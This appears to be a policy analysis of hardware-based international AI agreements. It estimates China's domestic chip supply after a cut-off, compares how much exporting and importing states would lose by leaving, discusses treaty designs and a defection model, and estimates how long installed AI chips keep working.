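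At a 35 per cent yield, a wafer would supply working dies for about 25 chips, so the million or so 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need 3,600 wafers a month. TSMC originally planned more than five times that capacity for its first Arizona fab. But SMIC's lines are crowded. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 companies competing for the same production, and Huawei's phones need advanced processors too. SMIC cannot expand quickly either, because some of its equipment takes more than 24 months to arrive.

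### The memory shortage

For now, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 1.5 million chips in 2026. The last column gives H100 equivalents, derived from Epoch AI's figures by counting each 950 as half an H100 and assigning the remainder to the 910C.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM | 380,000 |
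| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The 910C will soon drop off this list. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American export controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stock in 2026. Many of the 910C's processor dies were also foreign and came from about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers that Huawei obtained through another company despite the export controls. Epoch AI's smuggling figures are very uncertain because it infers them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

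The main domestic replacement has to come from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In late October Reuters reported that CXMT would start regular production within two months, though only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E worked. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a figure of about 70 per cent for SK hynix. CXMT would get roughly a third as much usable memory as SK hynix from the same number of wafers, and its decision to go ahead anyway shows how short of memory China is.

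CXMT plans to expand quickly. SemiAnalysis estimates that its HBM capacity will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But Hess (2026) notes in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that restrictions on importing critical equipment hinder the expansion.

Even if CXMT meets these targets, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. China would have much more memory by then, but Huawei's chips would provide much less computing power per unit of memory than Nvidia's.

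### Chinese lithography machines

China's fabs can make advanced processors because they imported the lithography machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. It can still buy some models, and it provided about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in the American Congress, would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese companies and servicing of the machines they already own. The servicing ban would directly disrupt current production, as Tom's Hardware points out.

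Immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. They are the best lithography machines China has. On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing them and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT. Reuters named the company as Aishengna the next day. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported that Aishengna had absorbed teams from China's two main lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Potkin's source also said that the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's.

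A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that China would not have these machines at commercial scale until the mid-2030s, meaning that fabs would be using Chinese machines for large-scale production of chips at the seven-nanometre generation, roughly SMIC's current level. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent on the July news, and some coverage treated the forecast as refuted, but the first machines a company delivers may be years away from production at that scale. ASML's EUV machines were tested and improved for about 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, before any fab used them commercially.

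The forecasters relied almost entirely on ASML's history and made two calculations. In the first, they took the time from the industry's early DUV machines to TSMC's commercial seven-nanometre production in 2018, which was 27 or 30 years, and added it to two early dates in SMEE's history. In the second, they matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007 and added to 2025 the 8 to 11 years that ASML and its customers needed after that. They did the same for EUV.

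| Commercial-scale milestone | From industry history | From matching machines |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for seven-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for five-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng hoped for mass production in 2027, and they expected a 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as that ASML machine, the matching method gives 2032 to 2035. The forecast should therefore probably be about a year earlier in light of the July report.

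Better reasons to doubt the forecast are that it rests on one company's experience and that China knows which of ASML's technical choices worked. China can also hire former ASML staff, steal designs, take apart imported machines and spend far more than ASML could. The forecasters list AI as a large uncertainty, since better simulation and automated experiments could shorten the work. Progress could also be slower, because Chinese fabs have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines while they could buy better ones, and a toolmaker learns mostly from machines running in a working fab. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was considerably more optimistic than the forecast, predicting fully domestic DUV machines by 2030.

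Aishengna plans to build only 20 machines a year. At that rate, it would need nine years to match the 180 that China imported in four, and each machine will probably print fewer wafers than an imported one. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that some critical parts still come from Japan, so a complete cut-off could stop production of the Chinese machines too.

EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-run project involving Huawei had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries, while about 100 recent graduates worked on copying components. Former ASML employees were essential to the project. This is a serious research effort, but salvaged parts cannot supply enough machines for a chip industry.

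### How much could China make alone?

Huawei's 2026 chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is a reasonable lower estimate of annual supply under a cut-off that begins now. The estimate leaves out smuggled parts, old stockpiles and imported chips, but assumes that the foreign machines already in Chinese fabs keep running.

If the cut-off came at the end of 2026, CXMT would have more capacity than it had for most of that year. Epoch AI counts only about a quarter of the HBM-based chips that CXMT's year-end capacity could support over a full year, because the new lines started late and chips take months to finish. If those lines ran for the whole of 2027, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM and perhaps 400,000 more with slower memory, for an upper estimate of nearly 1 million in the first year. Nvidia makes the equivalent of that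 many H100s in about two weeks. But the total would be several times the 100,000 or so H100s that a frontier developer typically had in 2025, so China could keep a substantial AI programme going if the chips worked well enough together.

By 2028, China might make 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents a year. The lower end is Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei using Chinese HBM. The upper end adds chips that rival companies make with their share of that memory, and chips that continue to use slower memory. Reaching this range requires CXMT to expand as planned, and after a full cut-off it would have to do so with machines it already had or could buy in China. Epoch AI also has an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That scenario involves 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026, which seems out of reach without foreign equipment.

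All these estimates could be too high if the cut-off included materials and servicing. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of photoresist for the main kinds of DUV machine at below 1 per cent. Without imported photoresist, mostly Japanese, SMIC and CXMT could print wafers only until their stocks ran out, unless Chinese suppliers improved first. The size of those stocks is not public. Japan's participation would therefore matter as much as America's. Chinese production could fall well below half a million H100-equivalents within a year if Japan stopped selling chemicals. If Japan kept selling them, memory would probably limit Chinese output first.

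## Do hardware commitments bind mainly states that import chips?

It is only partly true that hardware commitments bind mainly states that import chips. If other states issue the licences, any state that leaves will lose the use of its locked chips, whether or not it owns fabs. Fabs matter afterwards, because a producing state can start replacing those chips while an importing state has to find another seller. In late 2026 only the United States, together with its suppliers, could replace them quickly. China also produces chips, but they are still so few and so weak that it would lose nearly as much by leaving as an importer would.

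### What each kind of state loses on the day it leaves

A state that leaves the agreement can lose the use of its installed chips, deliveries of new chips, spare parts and software updates, and the computing power it rents abroad. The table assumes that the other parties act together. It also assumes that they issue the operating licences, except in the second row, where the chips only verify.

| Departing state | Installed chips | New chips | Parts and updates | Rented computing power abroad |
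|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer with licensed chips | Stop as licences expire | None | None | Lost |
| Importer whose chips only verify | Keep working | None | None, so breakdowns add up | Lost |
| Holder of one production step, such as the Netherlands | Stop as licences expire | None, unless it can bargain for them | None, unless it can bargain for them | Lost |
| United States | Stop as licences expire | Close to normal if its partners keep supplying it | Mostly from American companies | Small loss, because American companies run the largest clouds |
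| China | Stop as licences expire | Domestic only, perhaps 0.5 to 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year | Domestic for Huawei's chips, none for Nvidia's or for foreign fab machines | Lost |

Every state also keeps whatever unlocked chips it owned before the agreement.

Licensed chips would stop working in all these states. The United States would lose the most computing power at this stage because it has the most chips, though Washington seems unlikely to give other governments that power over it. Importers and producers differ in their supply of new chips and parts, and losing that supply would take time to have an effect.

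Four importing states lost server deliveries in November 2026, though none had left an agreement. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had ordered server makers to halt deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. New American curbs aimed at China's access to AI chips had taken effect the week before. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told customers that Nvidia would not allow the orders to ship, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

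An importer with verify-only chips would be in roughly this position if it left an agreement. Its data centres would keep running but could not grow. That would be expensive for Malaysia, which, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021.

Rented computing power could disappear faster than anything else in the table, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes. Governments may choose to move more slowly. The November curbs give cloud providers 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. Renting matters particularly to China. Aarne and Petrie note that Washington extended its export controls to several other countries partly because it feared Chinese organisations would use the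 chips there.

A state that controls one step of chip production would at first suffer the same losses as any other importer, but it could retaliate. The Netherlands could stop ASML's exports, though the damage would build slowly, and South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding memory. The other parties would therefore have a strong reason to negotiate before cutting such a state off, and it might never suffer the full penalty.

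### How a producing state could leave gradually

Aarne and Petrie think the main advantage of a ruleset is that it prevents a state from suddenly abandoning the agreement, since no state can rewrite the rules alone. But a state that makes its own chips could leave gradually by going back to making them without the guarantee processor. They think this is tolerable because other states would have a chance to react.

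How much time the other parties would have depends on the size of the chip industry in the state that leaves. If China made between 0.5 and 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year after leaving, it would need five to ten weeks of output to reach 100,000, the number a frontier developer typically held in 2025. Catching up would take longer than that, because China would also have to install and connect the chips, and frontier developers now have more computing power than they did in 2025. The other parties would therefore probably have months, rather than many years.

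A producing state can also use its fabs as leverage while it remains a member. The parties have to agree on which chips are powerful enough to need a guarantee processor. Software rules need the other states' signatures, but Aarne and Petrie note that nothing comparable would stop an independent producer from deciding that a class of chip no longer needs a guarantee processor. They conclude that the parties would have to keep renegotiating these thresholds. An importer has much less influence in these talks, because it takes whatever chips the producers agree to make.

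### Who signs the updates

In the simplest ruleset Aarne and Petrie describe, a fixed group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. The manufacturer builds each approver's public key into the guarantee processor during assembly. A clock on the chip tracks when each version of the ruleset expires. Versions might last three months, or only one month for the earliest ones so that the parties can correct mistakes quickly. A chip whose version has expired locks or falls back to a restrictive set of basic permissions.

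When the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current version, so no single approver can threaten to shut down every chip. But with three approvers and a majority rule, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. If one signature is enough for an extension, an approver could sign new rules in public while secretly extending the old, looser ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which version they are running, although a government could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit.

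These details favour producing states. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be states with a lot of bargaining power, and control of chip production is an obvious source of it. Under the single-signature rule, an approver that left the agreement could keep its installed chips running under the old rules indefinitely, while an importer without a key would need an approver's help.

An approving state that left the agreement would also keep its veto, since its key is in everyone's chips. The other states could extend the current rules but could not loosen them to compete with it. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state might secretly find a way around its own locks and then refuse to sign anything. A state that produces chips could reach the same position more slowly, without finding any flaw, by building unlocked chips while its rivals' existing chips were still restricted by the rules.

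Voting could remove the veto. If there were 100 votes and new rules needed 67, no state with fewer than 34 votes could block them alone. But a large majority could then write rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

### When would a state choose to stay?

Aarne and Petrie also offer a small formal model of two rival powers that have signed an agreement. Each can keep to it or secretly break it to gain a lead. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows. The model has four quantities:

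- U(C) is the value to a state of the agreement holding. It is set to 1 as the unit of measurement.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, as a multiple of U(C).
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI or a great-power war.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

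Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that defects therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it also wins. Its expected payoff is the value of winning multiplied by both probabilities, and the agreement holds if this is less than the payoff from staying:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1. This holds when P(W|D) is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74, so a state would need about a three-in-four chance of winning to benefit from defecting. If violations are detected quickly, neither of two equal powers would gain much of a head start, so P(W|D) should stay near 0.5 and the agreement should hold.

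Both inputs, U(W) and P(doom), are rough judgements. A state that valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their quantity might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because a race without coordination should be more dangerous, and because the respondents were probably not counting lesser disasters such as a war over AI.

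The result is sensitive to U(W). If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 0.56, which a modest head start could exceed. A higher P(doom) pushes it back up, to about 0.75 if the risk is one in three. At some level of risk, defecting never pays, however good the odds of winning. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition puts that level at 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when U(W) is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print it as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake.)

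### What changes when the two sides are unequal

The model gives both powers the same chances, but leaving the agreement would deprive a chip importer of more computing power than a producer. This difference enters the condition through P(W|D), since a state that loses most of its computing power is less likely to win a race. The table keeps U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, and gives an importer a 20 per cent chance of winning and a producer an 80 per cent chance. These chances are illustrative, and no study has measured them. The last column drops the assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe and values losing the race at half as much as the agreement, another illustrative figure.

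| Departing state | Chance of winning | Payoff if losing is worth 0 | Payoff if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer | 0.2 | 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Producer | 0.8 | 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 | 1.17 |

The importer stays because leaving is worth far less than 1 to it, while the producer leaves because leaving is worth 1.08, slightly more than 1. A single agreement can therefore give one member a strong reason to stay and still lose another, and it collapses if either leaves.

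The producer would gain only slightly by leaving, though. It would stay if the risk of catastrophe were above 17 per cent, which would bring its payoff from leaving below 1, or if the agreement were worth at least 8 per cent more to it. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion about a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning. They say joining could still be in its interest, and the weaker side could offer concessions if it wasn't.

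If defeat is counted as better than catastrophe, the payoff from leaving rises for both states, but much more for the importer, because it expects to lose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat and catastrophe as equal is unrealistic. Few governments would consider falling behind in AI as bad as nuclear war. Hardware commitments therefore still bind importers, but less strongly than the 0.27 figure implies.

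A larger problem with extending the model this way is that it describes secret defection by one of two equals. Its P(W|D) mostly reflects the head start that a cheat gains before anyone notices, which a state that withdraws openly does not have. Most importing states also have no prospect of winning a race for AI dominance, so even a value of 0.2 is too high for them. At zero, the model implies that they would never leave, but governments also leave agreements because of a change of leadership, a dispute over costs or a rule that their voters dislike. For a country like Malaysia, the table of losses is therefore a better guide than the formula.

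### Could another producer resupply an importer?

An importer does not need its own fab if someone else will sell it unlocked chips. Huawei is the obvious potential seller. The Straits Times named Malaysia and Egypt as markets it was exploring, and in June 2026 the company's regional cloud chief said it was considering Latin America (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

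The sales so far have been very small or have not happened. In August 2026 Huawei bid to build data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, relays Bloomberg's report that Huawei offered 1,408 of its best Ascend 950 chips for training and 600 more, either the same model or an older one, for running finished models. Together, the 2,008 chips would do about as much training work as a few hundred top Nvidia chips. Even so, the deal would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. A year earlier, Huawei had offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but only its second-best model, because it was making too few of the best one.

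The US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft within days. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September and agreed with Egypt's president to expand cooperation on AI, but the title of Lee's article, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026), suggests that the American side did better.

Malaysia's plans are larger. *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg report, described the government as leaning toward Huawei for a $494 million project meant to give it more control over national data. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) adds that Malaysia had signed nothing and that the chip was the 910C. The 910C would be an awkward choice because Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out in 2026 of the foreign memory used in it.

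If Beijing allowed Huawei to export a tenth of its expected 2026 output, that would be 150,000 chips, enough for about 75 orders the size of Egypt's. But those chips would equal only 88,000 H100s, which is less than a single frontier developer typically had in 2025 and about a day and a half of Nvidia's production. Chinese buyers would also object, since Huawei already cannot meet demand at home.

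So Huawei could supply enough chips to keep government services running in several small states that had left an agreement, but not enough to replace those of a large importer, let alone support a frontier programme there. The states most able to rely on Huawei are therefore those whose departure would matter least to others.

A state that used it would also remain an importer. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, argues that the chip supplier may also provide the software, maintenance, upgrades and later generations of hardware, so the buyer depends on it for years. The planned Egyptian system would include a national population database, which would be hard to move quickly to another supplier. In effect, the importer would depend on a single state that could cut it off, instead of a group of states.

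The other parties could also punish the buyer. The United States warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate its export rules. As Stan observes, this regulates a sale between two other countries, and no government had yet tested the warning by openly defying it. If Malaysia did so, it would risk a data-centre industry worth nearly $100 billion for a project worth about half a per cent of that. In November, with the new curbs in force, Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American rules.

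Exporting unlocked chips would break the agreement, so China could supply a departing importer only if it stayed out, left or cheated. If the United States left, exit would become much easier for importers, because Nvidia could resupply any that followed and their orders would be small relative to its output. An importer's exit cost therefore depends on whether *every* major producer stays in.

### A producer with few chips is still bound

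China could make its own chips after leaving, but far fewer than it would need to catch up with its rivals. It would also lose the foreign chips that its developers still prefer for training. In the formula, a China that left openly in 2026 would probably be nearer to 0.2 than to 0.8. The United States fits 0.8 better, mostly because its allies would probably keep supplying it. These estimates are rough because better algorithms could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

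One reason to put China's chances higher is that, under a ruleset agreement, everyone else's chips would still be bound by the rules when China left. A million unlocked H100-equivalents is a small share of the world's computing power, but it might be the largest *unrestricted* supply anywhere. China could then run experiments that rivals with many times as many chips could not.

That advantage would last only until the others responded. If their fabs began making chips without guarantee processors at Nvidia's 2026 rate, they could match a year of Chinese output in about two weeks. But the others would first have to notice what China was doing, agree on a response and redesign their products, and any of these could take much longer than the manufacturing. A verification-based agreement avoids most of this delay, but China would then keep all of its installed chips and so lose less by leaving.

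For now, hardware commitments would bind China fairly well if the United States and its suppliers stayed united, but they would bind the United States poorly because its suppliers would be unlikely to act against it. The commitments will bind China less as Chinese chip production grows.

### Why would an importer join?

An agreement that binds importers more tightly than producers looks unfair. With the formula's illustrative numbers, the producer stays only if the agreement is worth at least 1.08 to it, while the importer stays for anything above 0.27. A producer that bargains hard could use that gap to take most of the benefits. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that a lagging state might offer concessions to bring in the leader, in which case the states least free to leave would also be the ones making concessions to get others to join.

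Importing states already complain about this sort of arrangement. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked records of who was buying the chips. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

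But an importer that refused to join would still depend on decisions made in Washington. Adeli describes how these have changed. The Biden administration planned to sort countries into three levels of access, with 18 close partners at the top. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025 and has since negotiated access country by country. In July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into the same export group as core American allies, but four months later, buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia learned that Nvidia would not ship their orders.

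A treaty with written rules could improve on that, even if the hardware locks were tighter. An importer would know what it had to do to keep its chips running, and several states would have to agree before anyone could turn them off. Aarne and Petrie argue that a ruleset could give more states access to AI and some say over its development. The chips could also help with Malaysia's practical problem. If a chip can be used to prove roughly where it is, honest buyers can show they have not passed it on, and illegal re-exports become much easier to spot.

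But importers might not be free to choose whether to join. Aarne and Petrie imagine members coordinating to keep AI capabilities from states outside the agreement, somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. If members sold chips only to other members, most importers would have to join. A state that joined under this pressure would have more reason than most to place a small order with Huawei to keep its options open.

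Negotiators could offer importers better terms, but most of these would reduce the penalty for leaving. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one seat among the approvers. The group could then block harmful rules, though a single importer would have little protection from the other members. Negotiators could also guarantee a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which might cover most of an importer's needs. Or they could let any one of several major states issue the licences, so a departing importer could avoid the penalty if just one of those states were willing to license it.

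These concessions may carry little risk if only small importers receive them. A state that runs public services on approved models and has no frontier programme could leave the agreement without starting a race. Granting them to a large importer with the money and researchers to train frontier models would be much riskier, and such importers also have the most bargaining power to demand them.

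## How long do installed AI chips stay useful once supply stops?

If a state could buy no more AI chips, most of the ones it already had would probably still work five years later. A reasonable central estimate is that it would lose about 7 per cent of its computing power a year to breakdowns, within a range of 2 to 25 per cent. It would fall behind its rivals much faster, because they would keep adding newer chips. These figures apply only to unlocked chips and chips with only a verification function, because the others would stop working when their licences lapsed, long before they wore out.

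"Depreciation" can mean that chips break, that they lose value in their owners' accounts, or that newer chips outperform them. Only breakage reduces the computing power a state has.

### How often chips break

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains that this does not mean that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, because Meta counted interruptions, most memory errors clear after a restart, and a few machines can cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupted calculations on just seven servers caused 37 interruptions in a later Meta training job on about 32,000 chips.

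Replacements are a better measure of lasting losses. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. Zeoli converts these numbers to annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for the A100s and 0.82 per cent for the H100s. Because the H100 figure is based on only two replacements, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent a year.

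Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, and chips that are used harder might wear out faster. The evidence for this is weak. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4 per cent of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip cannot correct. That is only one kind of fault, but if large numbers of chips were wearing out, there would probably be more of these errors.

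The 18,688 chips in Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge machine, did much worse, lasting about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan to justify an annual loss of 30 per cent. Replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted considerably longer, so the original ones may have been unusually poor. Titan is still a warning for a state that depends on thousands of identical chips, since one defect could affect them all.

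*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case to a cut-off in these data, a cluster built entirely from second-hand parts, including 128 V100s, with no manufacturer support. In a year of operation it had 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight were failures of one AI chip, two network cards and five ordinary processors. The cluster lost 0.8 per cent of its AI chips, close to the rate on Delta. If every failed part had put one AI chip out of use, the loss would have been about 6 per cent. A state under a cut-off might do worse, because the researchers removed weak chips beforehand and could buy cheap replacements.

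### Why accounting lives are a poor guide

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. The large cloud companies mostly assume five or six years, but some have recently lengthened their estimates while others have shortened them. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers and network equipment from six years to five, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost it about $920 million in one quarter. Amazon attributed both changes to technology developing faster, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted by the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet.

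In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate of its servers' useful life to five and a half years. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the resulting cut in Meta's 2025 depreciation at $2.92 billion. These estimates reflect each company's plans for replacing its machines, not a change in the chips. Investors argue about them because they affect reported profits. *The Useful Life Question* recounts that Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused five companies of understating depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

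Even if Burry is right, the chips would not stop working any sooner. Spreading a chip's cost over six years lowers its book value by 17 per cent of the original each year, but does not reduce its computing power. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that lenders to the cloud company CoreWeave assume its AI chips lose all their value over six years. Yet CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after that chip's launch (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*).

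### How fast newer chips overtake old ones

Nvidia's chips have become about 18 times as fast in roughly seven years, or about 50 per cent faster each year. The table uses figures from Cao and colleagues for speed at 16-bit precision.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Compared with a V100 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 1 |
| A100 | 312 | 2.5 |
| H100 | 989 | 8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 18 |

Prices of old chips have fallen accordingly. A V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and $60 second-hand in March 2026, an average fall of 48 per cent a year. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory fell from $12,000 to $1,900 over about six years, an average of 27 per cent a year.

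Rents have held up better. By Zeoli's figures, the hourly rent of an A100 fell about 18 per cent a year from 2020 to 2026. Rents can also rise when chips are scarce, and the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. In October 2026, H100s still rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

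These prices are a poor guide to what an old chip would be worth after a cut-off. They fall because buyers can get better chips. A state without imports could not, so its old chips would probably become more valuable at home.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that AI chips last only about three years. That claim rests on the argument, reported by Fortune (2026), that a chip is finished once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and financing. But a government that has already paid for a chip and cannot replace it only has to consider whether the chip is worth its running costs. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, roughly a third of the rent it earns.

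Owners who could buy better chips have often kept old ones for longer than three years. Cloud companies retired Nvidia's K80 after about seven years, Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight, and Google kept the P100 for nine. Supercomputers are typically used for five to seven years, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). A state that couldn't buy better chips would presumably keep its old ones at least as long. The notes to the draft superintelligence treaty on If Anyone Builds It give AI chips a life of "only a few years", which looks too short for such a state.

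An old chip's usefulness depends heavily on the size of the model it runs. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a V100 processed about 1/17 as much text as an H100 when running a model with 8 billion parameters. With 70 billion parameters it managed only about 1/210, because the model was far too big for one V100's memory and had to be spread across many chips. A V100 performs 1/8 as many operations per second as an H100, so comparing chips by that measure would badly overstate what a stock of very old chips could do with large models. Old chips are more useful for small models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for models anyone can download and run keeps older chips useful, and a state could still run such models after leaving an agreement.

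Falling behind matters most if leaving starts a race. Suppose a state and its rival have equal computing power when the state leaves, and the rival's then grows by 50 per cent a year. If the state loses 7 per cent of its computing power each year to chip failures, it will have 24 per cent as much as its rival after three years. If none of its chips failed, it would still have only 30 per cent, so failures account for a small part of the gap. If the remaining members keep to strict limits on training, however, the departing state's old chips might stay good enough for frontier work much longer.

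### What would shorten or lengthen a chip's life

Almost all these failure rates come from operators who could order spare parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that many needed repair by the vendor. If nobody could repair anything, those rates would compound to a loss of 22 to 46 per cent in a year. But a server with one bad part can supply good parts to others, so the loss should be much smaller.

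Memory is harder to deal with because HBM sits inside the same package as the processor, so a data centre cannot swap it out. Spare rows of memory can take over from faulty ones, but an A100 or H100 can replace only 512 rows this way. Memory was also the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's job on 32,000 chips, at 23 per cent. Newer chips have more memory that can fail, and Cui and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on each H100 as on each A100. The V100's good record may therefore be too optimistic a guide to chips sold today.

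Network equipment rarely fails. Alibaba's figures, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), imply that about 0.7 per cent of links and 0.6 per cent of switches fail in a year. But a failed switch can cut off many working chips, and large training runs are sensitive to any fault. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that one failed chip can prevent a group of closely linked chips from working together normally. If 1 per cent of chips failed at random across racks of 72, about half the racks would contain at least one failed chip. Operators could regroup the working chips or write software that works around the failed ones.

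The software that handles breakdowns can matter more than the breakdowns themselves. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart each time, leaving 44 per cent of the time for training. They redesigned the software so that most of the cluster could keep training during a restart, which raised the share to 80 per cent. A state that lost access to such expertise could lose nearly half its useful training time even if it kept all its chips.

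Losing the manufacturer's updates would have a slower effect. The state would keep the software it had, but nobody outside would fix new faults or security holes, and newer AI programs might not support its chips. Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation in its main programming software in August 2025, eight years after launch. Skilled users can manage without that support. Cao and colleagues, for example, wrote their own software to run models across their V100s.

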